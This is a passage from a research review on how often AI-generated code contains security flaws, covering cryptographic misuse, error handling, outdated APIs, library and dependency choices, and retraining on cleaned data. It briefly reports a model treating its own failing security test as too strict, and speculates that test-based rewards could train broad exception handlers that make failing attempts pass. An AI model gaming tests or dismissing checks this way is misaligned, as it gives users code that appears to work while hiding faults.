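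*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 36 tasks that use Java's two built-in security libraries. It tested GPT-5.5, with its reasoning mode switched off, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. Each model wrote 30 programs per task under each of 11 conditions, for a total of 23,760 programs. A program was valid if it compiled and used the required library. The first author judged every valid program by hand before seeing CryptoGuard's results, then re-examined the cases where the two disagreed. Nobody else reviewed the programs, so the error rate of these judgements is unknown.

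When the prompt included only the task, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs and 58.5% of Llama's contained a misuse. GPT-4's rate on the same tasks works out to about 66%, but its prompts were worded slightly differently.

The improvement was uneven. Neither new model misused asymmetric encryption, which GPT-4 had misused in 24% of programs, partly by choosing RSA keys of 512 or 1,024 bits. But every valid program from Llama contained a misuse in six of the 12 task groups, and GPT-5.5 still had serious problems with deriving keys from passwords, storing keys and opening encrypted connections.

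The form of the request may explain some of these failures. Every prompt asked for a complete program in one class, with a main function to test it. A program that runs by itself needs a password from somewhere, and the shortest solution is to hardcode one, which the study counts as misuse. The connection tasks have a different problem. A Java SSL socket encrypts the traffic but doesn't check that the server has the right name unless the programmer turns that check on, so a model can again produce the misuse by leaving a default alone.

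Lu and colleagues then built a collection of 2,954 passages from official documentation, developer guides, secure code examples and descriptions of known misuses. For each task, a search program picked the five best matches to add to the prompt. Of the four search methods, BM25 compares words, while the other three compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so they can find relevant passages that use different words.

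| Added to the prompt | GPT-5.5: valid programs with misuse | Llama-3.3-70B: valid programs with misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| An instruction to write secure, modern code | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Passages found by BM25 | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| Passages found with Jina embeddings | 5.6% | 25.8% |
| Passages found with OpenAI embeddings | 7.4% | 29.5% |
| Passages found with Qwen embeddings | 14.2% | 27.8% |
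| Passages chosen by hand | 9.1% | 21.5% |
| API documentation only | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Developer guides only | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Code examples only | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of misuses only | 0% | 29.5% |

The zero in the last row covers 1,016 programs, but it overstates how well the method works. Lu and colleagues took the descriptions of misuses from the same list that they used for grading, so the model had in effect been told what it would be graded on. Still, GPT-5.5 could avoid all of these misuses without any change to its weights, so its usual mistakes were defaults that a few paragraphs could override. Llama was harder to correct. A general instruction barely changed its misuse rate, while complete examples cut the rate by more than half, perhaps because the model needed the exact calls. Most differences between the four single-source conditions are too uncertain to rank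 them.

### Rust, Python and C

The Java tasks often left the choice of algorithm to the model. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) specified the algorithm in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for Rust programs that used AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Both algorithms give the same kind of protection, and both need a nonce, a number that a program must never use twice with the same key.

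Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. Elsayed and colleagues checked these with CodeQL and with their own analyser, which searches the text for nine patterns and traces whether a program fills a nonce with fresh random bytes. In a trial on 20 known cases, their analyser found 14 of 18 misuses and raised no false alarms. It flagged 32 of the 56 programs (57%). All 32 had a fault in error handling, which accounts for the high rate. It flagged only two for critical cryptographic flaws, one because it reused a nonce and the other because it contained a fixed key. CodeQL reported two problems, both false alarms about a nonce that starts as zeros and then receives random bytes.

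The low rate of critical flaws suggests that naming a sound algorithm in the request prevents many mistakes, but the effective sample is smaller than the number of programs. The researchers generated ten programs at temperature 0 for each combination of model, algorithm and prompt, so the ten were probably near copies. DeepSeek's 20 compiled programs were all the programs from two such combinations. The researchers also attribute many compilation failures to invented functions such as `generate_nonce()`, but one of the programs that compiled calls that function, so some of these failures were probably due to missing imports.

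In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Python code from newer models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used a language model to turn examples from the CWE list into ordinary programming requests, and a filter to remove any mention of attacks. They kept the requests for which a model had written code flagged by Semgrep. When they then asked for secure production code and named the weakness to avoid, Semgrep still flagged 23% of the programs on average, and 12.7% were flagged and also passed their functional tests.

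These figures don't measure the rate an ordinary user would see, because Einstein and colleagues deliberately chose requests that cause trouble. They show that such requests are easy to find and still cause trouble when a warning is added. The researchers also had a program repeatedly rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each request), using Semgrep's findings as feedback. The best prompts cut the rate of flagged code by up to 48%. Semgrep also graded the results, so part of the gain could come from avoiding the patterns it detects. The same prompts helped on 203 tasks from real sessions between developers and coding agents, which makes a purely artificial gain less likely, although Semgrep graded those too.

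Blain and Noiseux (2026) report the highest rates in *Broken by Default*. They gave 500 security-sensitive requests to each of seven models from 2024 and 2025 and flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs.

| Model | Programs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4% |
| Mistral Large | 57.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% |

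Cryptography had the lowest rate of the five categories, at 25%. Integer arithmetic had the highest, at 87%, followed by memory allocation at 67%. The rates for these last two depend heavily on how the study defines a vulnerability. Its analyser, COBALT, first looks for risky patterns such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for *n* integers. It then uses Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to check whether any *n* makes the multiplication overflow. With 32-bit arithmetic, *n* = 2³⁰ + 1 makes the product wrap around to 4, so the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion integers.

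Z3 confirmed 1,055 of the roughly 1,950 flagged programs in this way, and Blain and Noiseux call these proven exploitable. The proof covers only the arithmetic, not whether an attacker can choose *n*, and on a 64-bit machine the same multiplication would normally not overflow for a positive 32-bit count. The researchers triggered six of seven flaws in running programs, but they chose the seven themselves. They also founded the company that makes COBALT, so they have a commercial interest in finding that other tools miss many flaws.

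### Results on newer models, and how the method changes the rate

On an early set of 250 programs, COBALT flagged 64.8%, while Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 7.6%. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar gap in a test of GitHub Copilot, where CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, and measuring a trend over time requires using the same tasks and detection method throughout.

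Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven developers, covering three successive releases from each, on 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task involves a security-sensitive operation but doesn't mention security. They took 100 samples per task from each model, 380,800 programs in total, and ran every program twice, once with ordinary inputs to see whether it worked and once with attack inputs to see whether it was safe.

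In all seven families, the newest release wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first release did, but no family closed the gap between working code and secure code. The gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro was as wide as the one an earlier study reported for Llama. Most models still wrote code that let attackers insert false entries into log files and extra headers into web responses. Some of the newest proprietary models made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. Most models had their highest vulnerability rate in C.

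This is better evidence about progress than the claim in a report by Wessling, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), that 45% of generated samples failed security tests and newer models did no better. The same paper cites Schreiber and Tippe, who analysed 7,703 public GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools. They detected at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python. This lower figure is consistent with the others because many ordinary files contain nothing an attacker could use.

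Agents that work in whole projects also leave many flaws. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes three benchmarks that attack or test complete solutions. In one, BaxBench, attacks succeeded against around half of the web applications that had passed their functional tests. Sun and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the most recent models with security results in this report, on their memory-safety tasks. Both models wrote less secure code when similar code in the project was insecure.

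### What happens when the user asks for secure code

If models write insecure code only by default, reminding them about security should prevent much of it. Wu and colleagues tried a one-sentence reminder, and it helped three of four models considerably. Other studies found effects ranging from similar to almost none.

| Study | Models | Measure | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
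| Lu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Valid programs with misuse | 36.6% | 17.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Valid programs with misuse | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Five older models | Programs flagged | 64.8% | 60.8% |

The tasks explain part of the difference. Lu and colleagues reminded the model to avoid outdated algorithms and modes, which comes close to naming the mistake. Blain and Noiseux saw modest gains for cryptography and authentication and almost none for memory allocation. Replacing one algorithm with another takes a single word, whereas an overflow check is an extra step that the model has to add in the right place. The newer models may also follow such instructions better, since GPT-5.5 gained far more than Llama from the same sentence.

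Reminders can also introduce new weaknesses. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) applied three prompting methods and further training to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two other models, and counted weaknesses with CodeQL. Every method eliminated SQL injection, but the code the models added to clean up user input often had validation flaws of its own.

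Sun and colleagues found that agents copied flaws from a project's existing code less often when given a general security hint or a specific warning about that code, but they didn't stop entirely. An instruction to follow the project's style made them copy more of them.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these results well. Mousavi and colleagues saw GPT-4 write code with MD5, a broken hash function, and then recommend the secure SHA-256 in the explanation below the code. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review the security of 89 programs the models had written, all with confirmed flaws, and the models identified the flaw in 70. Wu and colleagues report that one of Kimi-K3's own tests exposed a security problem, and the model treated the test as too strict.

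*TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognize secure code rather than how well they write it. The test used 1,000 functions in C, C++ and Java that programmers had repaired after a CVE report, and asked 14 models to choose between the original and repaired versions. When the prompt didn't mention security, GPT-5.4 chose the repaired version in about 86% of cases and Mistral Large in about 48%, which is no better than chance. Asking for the more secure version raised the average by only two to three points, and Codestral, a code model from Mistral, did worse when asked. A model that chooses the secure version when given both can still write the insecure one, because it isn't given an alternative to compare when it writes code.

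### Error handling

Poor error handling is harder to measure than weak cryptography because the right response to a failure depends on the program. The following short function looks plausible but is wrong in several ways.

```python
import requests

def latest_price(url):
    try:
        return requests.get(url).json()["price"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The call sets no timeout, and the Requests library has none by default, so the function can wait forever for a server that accepts the connection and then sends nothing. The function also doesn't check the status code, so it would accept a price from a response that the server had marked as an error. The handler catches almost every error and turns it into a price of zero. A lost connection, a renamed field and a typo inside the `try` block therefore all look the same to the caller, which may then sell an item for free.

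A better version is no longer:

```python
def latest_price(url):
    response = requests.get(url, timeout=10)
    response.raise_for_status()
    return response.json()["price"]
```

This version has no handler, so it passes the failure to the calling code, which may be better able to determine whether to try again, use an older price or stop. An empty handler, which catches an error and does nothing, is similar to the catch-all above but leaves even less trace. The equivalent mistake when a function reports failure through its return value is to ignore that value, as with the failed copy in the earlier backup example.

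The most concrete measurement comes from Elsayed and colleagues, who found that 32 of the 56 compiled Rust programs (57%) called `unwrap()` or the closely related `expect()` on cryptographic operations. Rust functions that can fail usually return a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error, and the programmer has to handle both cases. Calling `unwrap()` takes the value if there is one and otherwise stops the program. The researchers classify this as an unchecked return value, although the program does check the value and stops if it finds an error. On a server, an attacker could crash the process by sending a damaged message. In a short demonstration program, stopping is often acceptable, and it is safer than continuing with data that failed its integrity check. The 57% is therefore the share of programs that use a common Rust idiom, and the harm depends on where someone later pastes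 the code.

Some of the Java misuses are also failures of error handling, and more dangerous ones. A Java program can supply its own method for checking a server's certificate, which should throw an exception if the certificate is bad. An empty method never throws one, so it accepts every certificate, and an attacker can impersonate the server while the connection appears to be encrypted normally. Mousavi and colleagues found this flaw in most of GPT-4's programs for certificate validation. Lu and colleagues found misuse in every valid program that Llama-3.3-70B wrote for the same tasks.

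There is little research on where such habits come from, and He and colleagues found only two papers on the question. In one, human annotators rated generated code as equal to or better than human code in 94.2% of cases, and its authors suggest that the models had learned programmers' styles of checking input. That figure includes ties, however, so generated code could score well by matching human code that ignores errors. In the other, removing empty exception handlers and several other defects from the training data led to better generated tests, but because the defects were removed together, the effect of the handlers alone is unknown.

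A model could also learn to catch exceptions too broadly during reinforcement learning. If its reward depends on passing tests, an attempt fails when an unexpected error reaches the test. When a broad handler replaces the error with zero or an empty list, the attempt sometimes passes because that default happens to be the expected answer. The handler makes the attempt fail only when a test expects an exception or a different value. If the tests rarely check that errors are raised, broad handlers would raise the reward slightly more often than they lower it, and repeated training could turn that small advantage into a habit.

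This argument is a prediction based on how the reward works. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks where a network call, file operation or conversion fails. Counting `except` statements would not be enough, since a program with more handlers may handle errors better.

### Why the output doesn't reveal the cause

Many of these studies name training data as the likely cause of their results. Blain and Noiseux, for example, argue that models omit overflow checks because C code on the internet omits them. That may well be true, but they measured only the models' output. Models trained on plenty of code with checks could also omit them because the request asked for a short function. Library defaults, vague requests and surrounding code are other possible causes.

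Asking a model for its reasons doesn't identify the cause either. When Sun and colleagues asked agents why they had written vulnerable code, the answer in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. The controlled comparison of secure and insecure projects supports that explanation. But because an agent can point to a file it has just read and can't look up its training data, its answers would favour the project even if the training data had also contributed.

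An experiment by Asare and colleagues bears more directly on training data. They had Copilot continue the code that came just before real C and C++ vulnerabilities. According to Mousavi and colleagues, Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in about 33% of cases. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that it did so more often than it produced the repaired version. Copilot may have memorized the original files if it was trained on them. But the preceding code had already led one programmer into the mistake, and it could have led to the same error in a model that was never trained on the file.

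A stronger test would compare how often a model makes a given choice with how often programmers make it in a known corpus. Choices between APIs suit this test well because a program can count API names in both the model's output and the corpus.

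## Whether API choices follow their frequency in the corpus

If a model matches the frequencies in its training data, an API that appears twice as often as its rival in that data should also appear about twice as often in generated code. Researchers can rarely check this directly because they lack the corpus, so they usually count API uses in public code or use market shares.

### Deprecated calls and their replacements

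Library developers deprecate a function when they want programmers to stop using it, and they usually remove it a few releases later. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how often models still write calls to deprecated functions. They read the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries and paired each deprecated function with its replacement. In 2021, for example, the machine-learning library PyTorch deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

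They then searched public repositories for functions that contain either call. They found both calls for 145 pairs, with 9,022 functions containing a deprecated call and 19,103 containing a replacement. They also used these counts to estimate how often the calls appeared in the models' training data.

To build a test, they cut each function off just before the line with the call. This is a shortened version of their own example:

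```python
def solve_least_squares(matrix, rhs):
    assert version.parse(torch.__version__) >= version.parse("1.9.0")
    matrix, rhs = auto_cast(matrix, rhs)
    # the model writes the next line
```

Seven models, all from early 2024 or earlier, completed the functions with greedy decoding. A program sorted each completion by whether it used the deprecated call, the replacement or neither. Between 77% and 91% of completions used neither, often because many other calls could plausibly come next. The table gives the share of the remaining completions that used the deprecated call.

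| Model | Outdated code | Current code | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| CodeGen 6B | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The test would produce the result in the last column even if models did not match the frequency of calls in public code. In that code, 32% of the functions used the deprecated call, and the prompts contain outdated and current code in the same proportion. A model that always restored the original call would therefore score about 32% regardless of its training data.

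The difference between the first two columns shows how strongly the surrounding code affects the choice. Some clues are obvious, such as the check in the example above for PyTorch 1.9.0, the release that deprecated the old call. Others are variable names and neighbouring functions, which overlapped little between the outdated and current code for the same pair. Sun and colleagues later found that context had a similar effect on agents working in secure and insecure projects.

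Replacements were about twice as common as deprecated calls, so if models favour the more common call, they should switch from the deprecated call to the replacement more often than the other way round. CodeGen 350M did so in 22% of outdated contexts, against 9% in the opposite direction. CodeGen 6B showed no such preference, with figures of 10% and 11%. Larger models may read the context well enough that the overall frequency hardly matters. They may also have memorised some of these functions, which came from the kind of public repository that code models train on.

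The counts for individual libraries allow a closer comparison.

| Library | Deprecated share in public code | Deprecated share in completions |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 16% | Below 20% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | Below 25% |
| seaborn | 40% | 20–60% |
| pandas | 50% | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 61% | 40–100% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 50–70% |
| SciPy | 14% | 30–50% |
| scikit-learn | 45% | Below 20% |

The first five libraries fit the frequency explanation, but the design of the prompts makes that result more likely here too. PyTorch and SciPy are more interesting because models wrote deprecated calls more often than the prompts would suggest. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that some PyTorch functions merely moved to another module, keeping the same arguments and usually appearing in the same surrounding code. The context then gives little help in choosing between the old and new calls, so their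 frequency in the training data can have more influence. Wang, Huang and colleagues don't explain the scikit-learn result, but models may have failed to recognise many of the outdated contexts.

### Popular libraries and languages

Choosing a library is more a matter of judgement than replacing a deprecated function, where the official replacement is the right answer. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, 525 Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They left out tasks that named an external library used in the reference solution, and each model answered every task three times.

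All eight models used the same three libraries most: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. The reference solutions used NumPy in 220 tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported it in 340. In 152 of those 340 tasks (45%), the reference solution didn't use NumPy. This share was lowest for Qwen-2.5-Coder, at 35%.

These percentages aren't error rates, because a reference solution is only one way to do a task, and a task counted if any of the three answers imported NumPy. The prompt also told models to use at least one external library. One task, for example, asks for lists of random integers and their means. Python can do this without an external library, but NumPy is a natural choice for a model that has to use one. The instruction doesn't explain the general pattern, though, because the same libraries still dominated when Twist and colleagues removed it for two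 models.

A popular library is a sensible default when it does the job and the request leaves the choice open. More people have found its faults and written about its quirks, and the training data contains more examples of its correct use. All eight models used Requests and Beautiful Soup for a web scraper every time, and few programmers would object. A program that already uses pandas can use NumPy without installing anything more, because pandas depends on it. But in a short script that only needs an average, NumPy adds a dependency that somebody has to keep up to date.

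A model's preference for popular options becomes a bias when a project's requirements should change its choice but don't. Twist and colleagues asked eight models to write initial code for five projects in which speed or control of the hardware matters, and collected 100 responses per model for each project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. For a low-latency trading platform, six of the eight models wrote Python in at least 96% of responses. Yet when the researchers asked the models which language was best for that project, seven put C++ first and the other put Rust first.

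Knowledge about languages was therefore available but had little influence on the code. When GPT-4o-mini had to list the best languages before writing the trading platform, its use of C++ rose from 0% to 100%. This resembles the effect of context on deprecated calls, since C++ is much more likely to follow a discussion of speed.

Simple frequency matching doesn't explain the Python results well. GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in Python every time, even at temperature 1, although public code uses a wider mix of languages. Twist and colleagues suspect that developers give Python extra weight when they assemble corpora or during later training. Requests phrased as "write the initial code" may also resemble tutorials more than trading software, and a corpus could pair that wording with Python far more often than Python's overall share would predict.

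The researchers' comparison of older and newer libraries is weaker evidence of bias. Models used the web framework Flask in 88% of responses and its newer alternative FastAPI in 9%, although FastAPI was gaining GitHub stars faster. Stars measure attention, and a fast-growing library isn't necessarily a better choice for a small server.

Agents may show less of this preference because they usually work in projects where the libraries are already chosen. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests that agents had submitted to real projects. The agents used a diverse set of libraries and added a new dependency in only 1.3% of the pull requests.

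### Cloud providers

Some library choices also commit the user to a company's services. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for Python code in 30 situations that call for an outside service, such as recognising speech or sending email. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all providers appear equally often and approaches 1 when only one provider appears. The median was 0.80. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its responses.

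Zhang and colleagues compared the results for cloud hosting with market shares. Amazon held 32% of the market and appeared in more than 30% of the generated programs, but Microsoft Azure held 23% and appeared in only 2%. The researchers conclude that factors other than real-world popularity must contribute, such as how developers collect and process training data.

Azure's low share may instead show that market share is a poor estimate of corpus frequency. Market share measures what customers spend, and much of the code that runs on rented servers is private. A provider whose customers publish many Python examples will have a larger share of the corpus than of the market. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which is an odd way to request commercial hosting and could have favoured some providers. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, chose Google most often in 8 of the 15 situations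 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all serve. Google could have included more examples of its own services in the training data, but only Google could confirm that.

In 2% of about 571,000 responses to requests such as fixing a bug or translating a program to Java, models replaced a service that the user had already chosen. A preference that overrides code in the prompt is harder to defend as a default, although the low rate again shows how strongly existing code influences the models' choices. In a smaller test that included many prompts known to cause replacements, telling models to keep the named service reduced replacements by about 20 percentage points on average.

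### Versions with known vulnerabilities

A suitable library can still have vulnerable versions. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, asked for a version number beside every imported library, and checked each version against a vulnerability database. Depending on the model, between 36.7% and 55.7% of the tasks involved at least one version with a known CVE.

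The models made very similar choices. Of all the version numbers they gave for the web library Requests, 75% were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. Most of the CVEs were published before the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, so the information could have been in the corpus. But a security notice appears there far less often than a popular version number, which is repeated in a great many project files.

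The headline rates overstate how much the models contribute to the problem. If a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026 and counted any CVE in that release against the model. This explains why the most common vulnerable choice in their results is Django 6.0.1, which they attribute to all ten models. GPT-5.4's training data ends in August 2025, months before that release, and in the study the model never named a version newer than its cutoff.

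In a second set of prompts, the researchers asked for a separate list of dependencies. GPT-5.4 then specified a version for only 6% of library uses, so nearly all the versions were the newest available. Even so, 28.1% of tasks counted as exposed, compared with 46.2% when the model wrote version numbers beside the imports. The 18-point difference is a rough estimate of the harm from old versions, but a better one than the full 46.2%. The sample also contains only libraries with a CVE on record, and a program may never call the vulnerable part of a library.

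The versions that models named were typically 9 to 31 months older than the models' training cutoffs. For the models at both extremes, the researchers learned the cutoff by asking the model itself, which is unreliable. GPT-5.4, which has a published cutoff, lagged by about 16 months.

A lag of this kind would arise even if programmers upgraded promptly, because a corpus accumulates old code. Suppose everyone uses one release for three years and then switches to its successor on the same day, and the amount of new code per month is constant. In a corpus collected six months after the switch, the old release accounts for 36 of 42 months, or 86% of the mentions. Greedy decoding would then choose the old release every time. Wang, Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not count version numbers in any corpus.

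Asking models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped, but supplying a suitable version for each library reduced the share of exposed tasks to between 10.9% and 27.6%. A model can evidently use a better version when given one, as GPT-5.5 could use descriptions of cryptographic misuse.

Rates in real projects are much lower. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people. Agents selected a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases. Unlike the Stack Overflow sample, these changes weren't restricted to libraries with a CVE on record. By their measure, the net effect on security was still slightly negative for agents' changes (−98) but clearly positive for people's (+1,316).

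### Rare in the corpus or missing from it

Prevalence skew means that the corpus contains the better alternative, but less often than the worse one. An API released after the training cutoff is missing from the corpus entirely, so deleting old examples can't teach the model its name. The model needs newer training data or access to current information.

A crude way to distinguish the two is to supply the new name and see whether the model can use it. Wang, Huang and colleagues took up-to-date code in which a model had written a deprecated call, replaced the function's name with the new one, and let the model finish the line. CodeLlama's line exactly matched the original programmer's in 48% of cases, and the other open models' lines did in 31% to 44%. This suggests that the models had often learned to use the replacement, although a call to a function that has only moved can be easy to complete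 even if the model has never seen the new name.

Agents can look up what their training data lacks, and whether they do makes a large difference. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 60 tasks that implicitly invited them to add a dependency. They called a dependency stale if its declaration excluded the latest release.

| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5: stale runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: stale runs |
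|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The zeros for Python contrast with the old versions that Wang, Wu and colleagues found. These agents mostly added Python packages with a command that fetches the newest release, so they didn't need to supply a version number. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on a repository, has no such command, so both agents wrote version tags from memory, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. For Maven, Opus looked up the current version in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14, which probably explains much of the gap between them.

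A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and a few were chosen deliberately for compatibility with older software. Most, however, were used because an agent relied on its training data even though the current version number was available online.

Sharma and colleagues then added a program that rejected stale versions and told the agent which one to use. Nearly all the runs that had started with a stale version ended on the latest release. But in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek treated the correction as a possible attack in its reasoning, in one case because "v7 doesn't exist". A model can thus reject a correct version because its training data ended before that version's release. Opus didn't treat the correction as an attack, perhaps because its software labelled the message as trusted feedback.

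### Giving Copilot the code before a known bug

Comparing frequencies doesn't show whether a model repeats a particular mistake. Asare and colleagues came closer to showing this in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022). In their 153 cases, Copilot reproduced the original vulnerability 51 times (33.3%) and wrote the fix 39 times (25.5%). The remaining completions resembled neither version, according to *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023).

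The researchers concluded that Copilot was less likely than human developers to produce the same vulnerabilities. Their selection of cases almost guaranteed this result, because they chose only places where a programmer had made the mistake, which set the human rate at 100%. A fair comparison would also include places where programmers had avoided the mistake.

The results also don't show a clear tendency to copy bugs. Of the 90 completions that matched either the vulnerable or the fixed version, 57% contained the vulnerability. If both versions were equally likely, a gap at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time. Copilot's training data could also have contained both versions, since repositories keep their fixes and other projects keep unfixed copies.

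These figures describe a system from 2022, but newer models also repeat historical flaws, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did in tests by Wu and colleagues. Those models also reproduced the code around the flaws, which few programmers would write independently. This makes their output stronger evidence of copying than a matching bug alone, since many programmers could make the same mistake.

### Why a match isn't proof

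Popular APIs appear in more programs, but they also have more documentation, tutorials and answered questions, all of which can enter the training data. If a model tends to use Flask, the cause could be the number of programs that import it or the number of web pages that recommend it to beginners. Removing Flask programs from the code corpus would change only the number of programs.

Task difficulty can also distort the comparison. Programmers use different libraries for different mixes of jobs, and a model may use one library less often because its typical jobs are harder. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that the share of cases in which models produced either call of a pair varied widely between libraries, and was below 15% for SciPy and seaborn. A rate based on so few successes may be a poor guide to a model's choices in general.

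The corpus estimates are also uncertain. Public code in 2024 contained replacements that didn't exist when developers collected the data for a model such as CodeGen, released in 2022. He and colleagues note that researchers can't reliably trace an output to its sources when developers don't disclose where the training data came from.

StarCoder2, one of the seven models in the deprecated-API study, is an open model that BigCode trained on The Stack v2, so researchers could count the API calls in its actual training data. Exact counts would still not separate the effect of an API's popularity from the effects of its documentation and difficulty. Separating them requires retraining on altered data.

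## Removing insecure code and retraining

The most direct way to test whether flaws in training data carry over into a model's code is to train the model twice, once on the original data and once on the same data without the flawed examples. If the second model writes code with fewer flaws and nothing else has changed, the deleted examples were a cause. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 4.4 million Python functions.

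### One model, two versions of the data

Improta and colleagues started from about 24 million Python files in The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and extracted every function with a docstring. They removed parameter lists and usage examples from the docstrings, put all the code in one format, and dropped tests, placeholders and very long functions. This left about 5.5 million pairs of a description and a function. They used 80% of the pairs for training, 10% to choose the best version of each model, and 10% for the final test.

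Their Semgrep scan, covered in the corpus audits above, flagged 219,723 training functions (4.98%) and found syntax errors in another 37,253. Of the 686 rules, 582 concerned security. More than half of the issues were breaches of good practice, such as opening a file without naming its encoding or sending a web request without a timeout. About a fifth of the flagged functions had a security weakness. The most common was unsafe deserialisation, turning stored data back into objects in a way that can let an attacker run code.

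The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) two copies of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open model, one on the full set and the other on the 4,156,154 functions without a flag or syntax error. Each model wrote code for the same 551,641 test functions from their descriptions and signatures, and the researchers checked the results with Semgrep.

| | Before fine-tuning | Full set | Cleaned set |
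|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems with tests. The difference between 51% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but a benchmark this small could also miss a real loss of a few points.

One description asked for a hashed column made from a vehicle's listing ID. The two models' answers differed only in the hash function they called. In simplified form:

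```python
digest = hashlib.md5(data)     # trained on the full set
digest = hashlib.sha256(data)  # trained on the cleaned set
```

Semgrep flags the first version as CWE-327 because attackers can construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash. That matters for digital signatures but probably not for a column of listing IDs, so the flag here indicates a bad habit more than a vulnerability. Switching to SHA-256 would also silence the warning in code that stores passwords, but it wouldn't protect them well, because SHA-256 is so fast that an attacker with a stolen database can try billions of guesses.

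Both models answered the same prompts, so Improta and colleagues could compare them prompt by prompt. They report an odds ratio of 6.37, which is the number of prompts where only the first model wrote flagged code divided by the number where only the second did. This ratio and the percentages above imply that the first model wrote flagged functions for about 32,300 prompts, and that the second avoided a flag on roughly 24,100 of those. They also imply that the second model wrote flagged code on about 3,800 prompts where the first had not.

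### How much of the improvement concerns security

The headline figures combine security weaknesses with untidy code. Improta and colleagues also give the total number of issues and the share in each category. The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of issues rather than of functions, and multiplying them by the totals gives the number of issues in each category. These counts are comparable between the two models because both wrote the same number of functions.

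| Type of issue | Before fine-tuning | Full set | Cleaned set | Change from full to cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Good practice | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All issues | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

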